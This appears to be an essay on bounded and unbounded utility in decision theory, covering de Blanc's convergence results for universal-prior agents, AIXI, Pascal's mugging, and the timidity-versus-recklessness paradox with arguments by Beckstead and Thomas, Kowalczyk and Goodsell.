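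Next, we turn each program n into a hypothesis about the environment that agrees with all the tests so far. For any other input, the hypothesis runs program n on k to get a number m, then searches for an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least m. We can construct this hypothesis mechanically from n, so we can compute a lower bound on its probability.

Let q(n) be a whole number large enough that each hypothesis built from the first n programs has a probability of at least 1/q(n). Since q is computable, B(n) is greater than q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, the program that produced B(n) gives a hypothesis whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value and whose probability is at least 1/q(n), so it contributes at least 1, in absolute value, to the expected utility. The expected utility is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of this size, and it can't converge.

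If utility is bounded, the sum always converges. So for an agent with such a prior and a computable utility function, expected utility converges if and only if the utility function is bounded.

### Agents that keep acting

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that exchanges actions and perceptions with its environment forever. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, again with a computable lower bound. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions and must be "computably unbounded from above". This means that, for some finite beginnings of the sequence, a program can compute a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and that these minimums have no upper limit. The condition must hold for the futures still compatible with what the agent has seen.

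For example, suppose an agent's utility is its bank balance in ten years. A sequence of perceptions that includes a balance of m dollars on that date guarantees a utility of m, whatever happens later, and m can be any number.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if utility is computably unbounded in both directions, it is undefined. The proof resembles the earlier one, but uses environments that give the agent a valuable sequence of perceptions whatever it does. These environments affect every policy equally, and since they are consistent with everything the agent has seen, further evidence doesn't rule them out.

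An agent like Wakker's, which ranks only lotteries with finite expected utility, could therefore not rank any of its actual options.

De Blanc suggests four changes that would avoid the result. The simplest is to bound utility. Another is to consider fewer environments, but this means giving some computable environments probability zero. A third is to let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, though the theorem may still hold for some utility functions of this kind. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions the most philosophically questionable one, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

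The last option is to use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example equals the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. This is unbounded, but its expectation is finite under his illustrative prior, which gives the ith program a weight proportional to 2^(−i). The ith program takes only about log₂ i bits to describe, so utility grows much more slowly than probability shrinks. With Solomonoff's weights of 2^(−K), the expectation would be infinite again. An agent with this utility function would also value little besides the complexity of what it perceives.

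### AIXI and bounded rewards

AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, is the standard model of an ideal agent with a universal prior. It considers every environment in a very broad class, weights each by 2^(−K), and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that each reward comes from a finite set and that the weights that discount later rewards have a finite sum. The total reward lies between two fixed numbers, so its expectation is always finite.

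Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's possible histories. Continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This greatly widens the range of goals the agent can have, but it doesn't allow unbounded utility. Suppose there were histories with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions, so infinitely many of these histories must begin with the same step, infinitely many of those must share the next step too, and so on. These shared steps form a single history. Other histories that agree with it for as long as we like would have arbitrarily high utilities, which continuity forbids.

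Bounded utility alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets a reward only the first time it presses a button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if this happens at time t. The reward is always below 1, but waiting one more step always increases it, so an agent that keeps waiting for a larger reward never presses the button. Continuity, or discounting in AIXI's original form, rules out this problem.

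Bounded rewards do not stop every mugging either. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and AIXI expects 0.5. A mugger offers the maximum in return for a sacrifice of one millionth of the range. AIXI accepts if it thinks the sacrifice raises its chance of getting the maximum by more than 2 in a million. Multiplying every reward by 10^100 does not change this threshold, because the sacrifice and the possible gain grow by the same factor. A bound protects an agent only against offers whose probability of success is smaller than the ratio of the sacrifice to the possible gain.

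### Penalising influence

Another approach is to change the prior. Yudkowsky considered penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory, but he worried that this would make the agent believe false things. It might conclude that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation to simulate.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more targeted penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* quotes. He argued that if one person decides the fate of N people, only one in N of them can be in that position, so the probability that you are that person should include a factor of 1/N. The prior probability of the mugger's story becomes 2^(−K)/N, and the expected number of lives at stake is 2^(−K)/N × N = 2^(−K), however large N is.

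The penalty also blocks de Blanc's proof, because his theorem requires a computable lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis. The penalty depends on N, and the only way to find N may be to run a program that could take any amount of time or never stop. A lower bound on 1/N that we could compute from the program alone would give us a computable upper bound on N, which the argument about B rules out.

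A commenter on Christiano's post proposed a version for utilities in general. It reduces the probability of each hypothesis according to how much the best and worst policies would differ under it. If the reduction is at least proportional to this difference, each hypothesis contributes a limited amount to the comparison between policies, and the sum converges. The commenter doubted that this would be useful.

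The main problem with the penalty is that it prevents the agent from learning that it has great influence. Suppose the mugger makes the stars spell out his name. If the agent thinks there is at least a 10^(−20) chance that it is hallucinating, the sight can raise the odds of his story against hallucination by a factor of at most about 10^20. With a penalty of 1 in 10^100, the agent would remain almost certain that nothing unusual was at stake. Such confidence seems unreasonable, since people can be in unusual positions.

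The penalty also fits Yudkowsky's story better than Bostrom's, in which all the happy days belong to Pascal, so he isn't one of 10^18 people who might have been in the decisive position. One could count days instead of people and ask why today should be the day that decides all the others, but this is a different principle and needs its own defence. Christiano also objects, as an earlier section explains, that many people in ordinary positions who make similar decisions may together have stakes just as large.

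### Ignoring small probabilities

Most people would dismiss the mugger because his story is so unlikely. Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century that we treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and several philosophers have recently defended versions of this rule.

In 2014, Nicholas Smith published an argument that we may ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. He argues that every theory lets us ignore outcomes with probability exactly zero, but people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, so we could ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on up to 1. Smith himself prefers a threshold that depends on the lottery. If a lottery has finitely many outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of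 the least likely one. This solves the problem of the St. Petersburg game but not the mugging, which has only finitely many outcomes.

Bradley Monton objected in 2019 that maximising expected value is usually justified by gains and losses averaging out over many choices, but we live only once. Someone who accepted a gamble with Bostrom's 1 in 10^16 chance of success every second for 80 years would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever winning. Wilkinson finds this objection plausible for choices that affect only the chooser. For moral choices, he replies that countless people make decisions, and their gambles will pay off if there are enough of them. This works only if the gambles succeed or fail independently. Payments to muggers who claim to come from the Seventh Dimension are not independent, because all of them are wasted if it doesn't exist.

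The effect of any fixed threshold also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If each of 2 million raffle tickets wins a different car, an agent who ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in a million would ignore every car and treat a ticket as worthless. If the cars were identical, the same agent would value a ticket as a sure car. The agent could group similar outcomes together, but would then need a rule for deciding which outcomes are similar enough.

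The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited because they violate Independence. Suppose someone ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 1,000 and otherwise maximizes expected money. She has a ticket that gives her a 1% chance of reaching a second round, where she would have a 5% chance of winning $1,000. Her overall chance of winning is 1 in 2,000, so she considers the ticket worthless and pays a cent to exchange it for one that gives her $10 if she reaches the second round. If she doesn't reach it, she has lost a cent. If she does, she now prefers a 5% chance of $1,000, worth $50, to the $10, so she pays another cent to change back. She ends up with the gamble she started with, minus one or two cents. As with Lin, sticking to a plan not to change back would mean acting against her preferences at the time.

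### How low must the bound be?

Bounded utility avoids these sure losses, because an agent who maximises the expectation of a bounded u satisfies Independence. But whether it stops a particular mugger depends on the size of the bound. Suppose Pascal's utility for d extra happy days is

u(d) = M × d/(M + d),

which is close to d when d is much smaller than M and approaches M as d grows.

If M is 10^12, no offer can be worth more than 10^12 to Pascal, so an offer with a probability of 1 in 10^16 has an expected utility of at most 0.0001. His wallet is worth 1, so he keeps it. If M is 10^20, the mugger's offer of 10^18 days has a utility of about 0.99 × 10^18 and an expected utility of about 99, almost the same as without a bound. Pascal then hands over his wallet, even though all his expected utilities are finite.

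To refuse every offer at this probability, Pascal needs a bound of at most about 10^16. But if he gave a more convincing mugger a 1 in a billion chance of being honest, he would need a bound of about a billion. Lowering the bound also changes his preferences about offers that don't involve muggers. With M at a billion, he would prefer a billion happy days for certain to a 49% chance of a longer life, however long.

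## What does an agent give up by having a bounded utility function?

Suppose an agent's utility for saving x lives is u(x) = x/(x + 1,000), which rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. Saving a million lives has a utility of about 0.9990. A gamble with a 99.8% chance of saving some larger number, and a 0.2% chance of saving nobody, has an expected utility below 0.998, however large the number is. So the agent would rather save the million for certain, even if the gamble offers a 99.8% chance of saving everyone who will ever live.

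The same function makes the agent's attitude to risk depend on how much good already exists. Let x count all the good lives in the world, including those the agent can't affect. If there are none yet, the agent prefers adding 1,000 lives for certain to a 50% chance of adding a million. If there are already a million, it prefers even a 0.2% chance of adding another million to adding 1,000 for certain. The second million adds only about half as much utility as the first life. If x counts only the lives that the agent itself saves, its choices still depend on how many it has already saved.

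### The devil's trades

Accepting every gamble of this kind also leads to trouble. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

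The paradox doesn't depend on these numbers, or on the good being years of life. Every ranking of lotteries must have at least one of these features:

- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some finite payoff x, and some probability of getting it, such that no larger finite payoff makes up for a slight decrease in that probability.
- Recklessness: the ranking is fanatical about payoffs of this kind, so any chance of a large enough finite payoff, however small, is better than a given sure one.
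- Non-transitivity: some lottery A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

This follows from the chain of small steps in Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism. Every step holds for a ranking that isn't timid, so if the ranking is also transitive, it is reckless.

An agent who maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded. An agent who values x years at x/(x + 1,000) accepts the devil's first six trades, which give a 99.4% chance of a million years, but refuses the seventh, however many years the devil offers.

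The Lifespan Dilemma is an earlier version, which Yudkowsky devised from an argument by Wei Dai. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes an agent who can either probably live for about 10^(10^10) years or accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^1000 chance of living unimaginably longer. Most people prefer the first option, but a long chain of small, attractive steps leads from it to the second. At the devil's rate of 0.1% per trade, the chain takes about 2.3 million steps.

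Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. They are not inclined to do so, but they accept that their argument gives some support to those who are. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to them that people can sometimes violate decision theory without being irrational, and should do so when it leads to paradox. On this view, the dying person may stop trading, but it remains unclear when they should stop.

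### What timidity costs

Timid agents sometimes turn down a huge gain to avoid a tiny and much less likely loss. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the lottery so that it saves 10,000 lives with probability 9.9% and 999 lives with probability 0.1%, which seems much better. The next change makes the prizes 100,000 and 998 lives, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks that no 9.9% chance could be better than the original lottery must therefore reject at least one of the changes.

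The agent with utility x/(x + 1,000) rejects the seventh change, which would raise the larger prize from 1 billion lives to 10 billion and lower the smaller one from 994 to 993. It does so even though the larger prize is 99 times as likely as the smaller one.

An agent with a bounded utility function can still take strange long shots. In a variation on one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, historians report that a billion good lives have been lived, but there is a one in a million chance that the records are forged and the true number is zero. The agent can either save a million people if the records are accurate or save ten people if they are forged. It chooses the second option, which will almost certainly save nobody, because ten lives added to zero are worth about 10 million times as much to it as a million lives added to a billion.

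If utility also has a lower bound, similar problems arise for suffering. Suppose the agent assigns x years of misery a utility of −x/(x + 1,000). Instead of a million years of misery, it would choose a gamble with a 99.8% chance of any longer period, however long, and a 0.2% chance of no misery. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than the cases about good outcomes, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

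Other ways of avoiding recklessness aren't clearly better than bounding utility. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, agents may give the worse outcomes of a lottery more weight than expected utility theory does. But even a small chance of a prize gets positive weight, so a large enough prize outweighs any sure thing unless utility is bounded.

Beckstead and Thomas also construct a careful version of the rule that agents should ignore small probabilities. Their version ignores the best and worst tails of a lottery, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. Under this rule, a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. The agent also still takes long shots whose probabilities are just above the threshold.

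### What recklessness costs

Earlier sections showed that unbounded utility leads to violations of dominance. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness does too, even for agents who don't maximise expected utility. Given any payoff x₀, a reckless agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some payoff x₁ to x₀, a 1/4 chance of some x₂ to x₁, and so on. The lottery that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ for every n is at least as good as each of these chances alone, so, like the St. Petersburg game, it is better than every outcome it can give.

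Reckless agents also become obsessed with infinite payoffs, if they give them any chance at all. Living forever is better than living any finite number of happy years, so a reckless agent must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite number of happy years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is correctly almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If its members were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to get one, and almost nothing on building a utopia.

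Uncertainty about ethics can make an agent reckless even if its favourite theory is timid. Suppose that the agent and every theory it finds at all credible rank simple lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that the agent prefers A to B whenever every such theory ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks A higher. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If the theories agree that more of some good is better, and even one of them has unbounded utility for that good, then so does the agent. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. An agent could instead follow the single theory it considers most likely.

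### Lives in another galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas object most vividly to the way timid agents take account of distant events they can't influence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another galaxy contains a million good lives. A timid agent can choose between two ways of creating lives in our galaxy.

| | Probability 50% | Probability 1% | Probability 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
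| Lives created by option B | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Lives created by option C | any number N | 0 | 0 |

With option B, the world has a 51% chance of containing a million lives, so the expected utility is 0.51 × 0.999 = 0.5095. With option C, the expected utility is below 0.5, however large N is. So the agent prefers a 1% chance of creating a million lives to a 50% chance of creating any number. If it knew the other galaxy was empty, it would prefer C, even if N were only a million. Every timid ranking of this kind has such cases. In some of them, C is a trillion times as likely as B to succeed and creates a trillion times as many lives.

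The natural principle behind this objection is Separability, which says that lottery X is better than lottery Y if and only if X together with some lottery A over distant lives is better than Y together with A. But Russell shows that Separability is also a problem for unbounded utility, because it is inconsistent with stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

His proof adapts Seidenfeld and colleagues' argument about St. Petersburg tickets, with lives in place of dollars. Stochastic dominance and Separability imply that two copies of a St. Petersburg lottery, one here and one far away, are better than two slightly worse lotteries in the same places. But with a second coin, the worse lotteries' prizes can be arranged so that the two pairs always create the same total number of lives as each other.

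Russell also proves the result without assuming that only numbers matter. He instead assumes Compensation, the principle that large enough improvements far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. So Separability, stochastic dominance and Compensation can't all be true. If we restrict Separability to simple lotteries, the three principles become consistent and imply fanaticism, but it is hard to see why distant lives should be irrelevant only when lotteries have finitely many outcomes.

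An agent with bounded utility can satisfy the unrestricted principle by assigning each region its own bounded utility function and adding the results, so that distant lives never affect its choices here. But it then violates Compensation. Suppose there are two galaxies, and the agent's utility function for each is x/(x + 1,000), where x is the number of lives there. If our galaxy has one life and the other has a billion, no number of additional lives in the other galaxy could make up for losing the one in ours. The agent's choices also depend on where it draws the boundaries between regions.

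### Does every life count equally?

Yudkowsky has said that the utility function is "not up for grabs". On this view, decision theory should help agents pursue the values they already have, so someone who cares about every additional life shouldn't stop caring because unbounded functions make theorems harder to prove. Utilitarians have a specific reason to agree, since they think improving n lives is n times as good as improving one. But Goodsell points out that utility would be unbounded even if it grew only as the square root of the number of happy lives.

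Goodsell defends unbounded utility with an argument he credits to Vann McGee. A fair coin will decide whether the world contains one happy person (heads) or a vast population, most of whom will die painlessly as babies (tails). You can either give the one person a bar of chocolate if the coin lands heads, or save all the babies if it lands tails. If utility is bounded and enough people would survive anyway, you should choose the chocolate, which Goodsell considers ridiculous.

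Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives an argument that requires no measure of how valuable lives are. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat can certainly reach the small island, but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island, and that every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival. If it heads for the large island, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is higher. According to Kowalczyk's Greater-Chance Principle, it is better if everyone affected has a higher chance of being saved, so the boat should head for the large island.

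Knowing who is on which island shouldn't change this, because in every state of the sea the same number of people survive as before. To make this step, Kowalczyk assumes that it doesn't matter which people the boat saves, that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state, and that "at least as good as" is transitive. The argument works for any numbers, so heading for the large island is better whenever its population multiplied by the chance of reaching it is greater than the population of the small island. This implies fanaticism about saving lives.

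The agent in the opening example must reject one of these assumptions. Suppose there are a million people on the small island and 10 million on the large one, which the boat has a 99.8% chance of reaching. If nobody knows who is where, heading for the small island gives each of the 11 million people a 9.1% chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each a 90.7% chance. The agent still heads for the small island. This seems to me the most serious drawback of a bound on the value of lives saved, because the agent gives every person it is trying to help a lower chance of survival.

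The argument appeals to more than utilitarians. Even people who ignore small probabilities can accept the Greater-Chance Principle, because it never requires anyone to trade the size of a benefit against its probability. Kowalczyk also suggests that fanatical conclusions still make us uneasy because we are unsure of the tiny probabilities involved. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the true chance could be anywhere between 1 and 9 in 400 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is between 0.25 and 2.25. We should then be unsure whether donating is better than saving one life for certain, even if fanaticism is true.

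### Equal chances for each person

One might try to generalise Kowalczyk's reasoning and judge every lottery by what it offers each person. In 2021 Goodsell proved that this is impossible, even without assuming that value is unbounded or that a population can be infinite. These conditions are inconsistent:

- Anteriority: two lotteries are equally good if each possible person is equally likely to exist under both and, given that they exist, equally likely to have a life at least as good as any given level.
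- Stochastic dominance, in both its weak and strict forms.
- Mix-and-Match: there are infinitely many possible people such that any finite number of them could be the only people who exist, at any levels of welfare. For any probabilities that sum to 1, and any outcomes assigned to them, there is a lottery that gives those outcomes with those probabilities.
- Transitivity of "equally good".
- Pairwise Anonymity: replacing one person with another at the same level of welfare doesn't change how good an outcome is.
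- Addition Comparability: there is some outcome with a finite population, and some level of welfare, such that adding two people at that level makes the outcome better or worse.

For the proof, toss a coin until the first head comes, on toss n, and then toss a second coin. Under lottery C, the second coin decides which of two separate groups of 2ⁿ people comes into existence. Under lottery D, it decides whether both groups exist or neither does. Each possible person has the same chance of existing under C and D, so by Anteriority the lotteries are equally good. But the numbers of people added are these:

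| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The lotteries differ only in that C adds two people where D adds none. If adding two people makes things better, C stochastically dominates D, and if it makes things worse, D dominates C. Either way, they aren't equally good. Goodsell thinks we should reject Anteriority, since the other conditions are harder to doubt.

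The theorem weakens one reason for preferring unbounded utility, but it doesn't favour bounded utility, because Anteriority is also false for agents with bounded utility. If we restrict Anteriority to lotteries that could bring only finitely many people into existence, it is consistent with the other conditions. But the restricted principle requires an agent to be indifferent between adding one of two people, chosen by a coin toss, and a coin toss between adding both and adding neither. If the agent maximises expected utility, the second person must then add as much utility as the first. The same holds however many people already exist, so utility is unbounded if additional lives matter at all. An agent with bounded utility must therefore reject even the restricted principle. Defenders of unbounded utility can accept it, but they must explain why Anteriority fails when there are infinitely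 many possible people.

Goodsell suggests a further problem if a single life can be arbitrarily good. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive the same St. Petersburg prize in units of welfare. If they instead hold tickets like Seidenfeld and colleagues' X₁ and X₂, each has the same chances as before, but their total is always 2 units higher. This is a problem for the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give each person the same chances. One way out is to bound how good each life can be, but not the number of lives. Goodsell shows that the principle restricted in this way is consistent with the rest of his decision theory, but an agent with such values is still fanatical about the number of lives.

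### Bounded utility without bounded value

An agent with bounded utility can still always prefer to save more lives. For example, if its utility from saving x lives is arctan x, which rises forever but never reaches π/2 (about 1.571), it prefers saving 100 lives to saving 10, and 1,000 to 100. When outcomes are certain, it makes the same choices as an agent that values every life equally. The two can differ only when outcomes are uncertain. The agent with bounded utility would rather save 10 lives for certain than take a 93% chance of saving any number, however large.

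An agent with bounded utility doesn't have to consider additional lives almost worthless, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent preferences among lotteries and don't have to measure how good outcomes are. Beckstead and Thomas accept that utility could be bounded while value is not, and describe this as extreme risk aversion about value itself. But distinguishing utility from value doesn't remove the problems above, because they all concern choices under risk and the rescue argument doesn't rely on amounts of value.

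If the utility function is stretched, the agent's strange refusals begin only at much higher numbers. With arctan(x/10^15), an agent choosing among gambles with up to a trillion lives at stake behaves almost exactly as if every life counted equally. But stretching the function also makes the agent accept worse odds from a mugger, as Pascal did when his bound was too high.

A bounded agent can also treat some goods as infinitely better than others if it uses bounded lexicographic utilities like Maggie's. Eternal life could then rank above any finite number of years, just as the aquarium ranks above the park. This doesn't help with finite numbers of lives or years, because the utilities at each level must still be bounded, so the agent still refuses one of the devil's trades. Lexicographic utilities also make the agent prefer any chance of eternal life to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas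 counted this obsession with infinite payoffs against recklessness.
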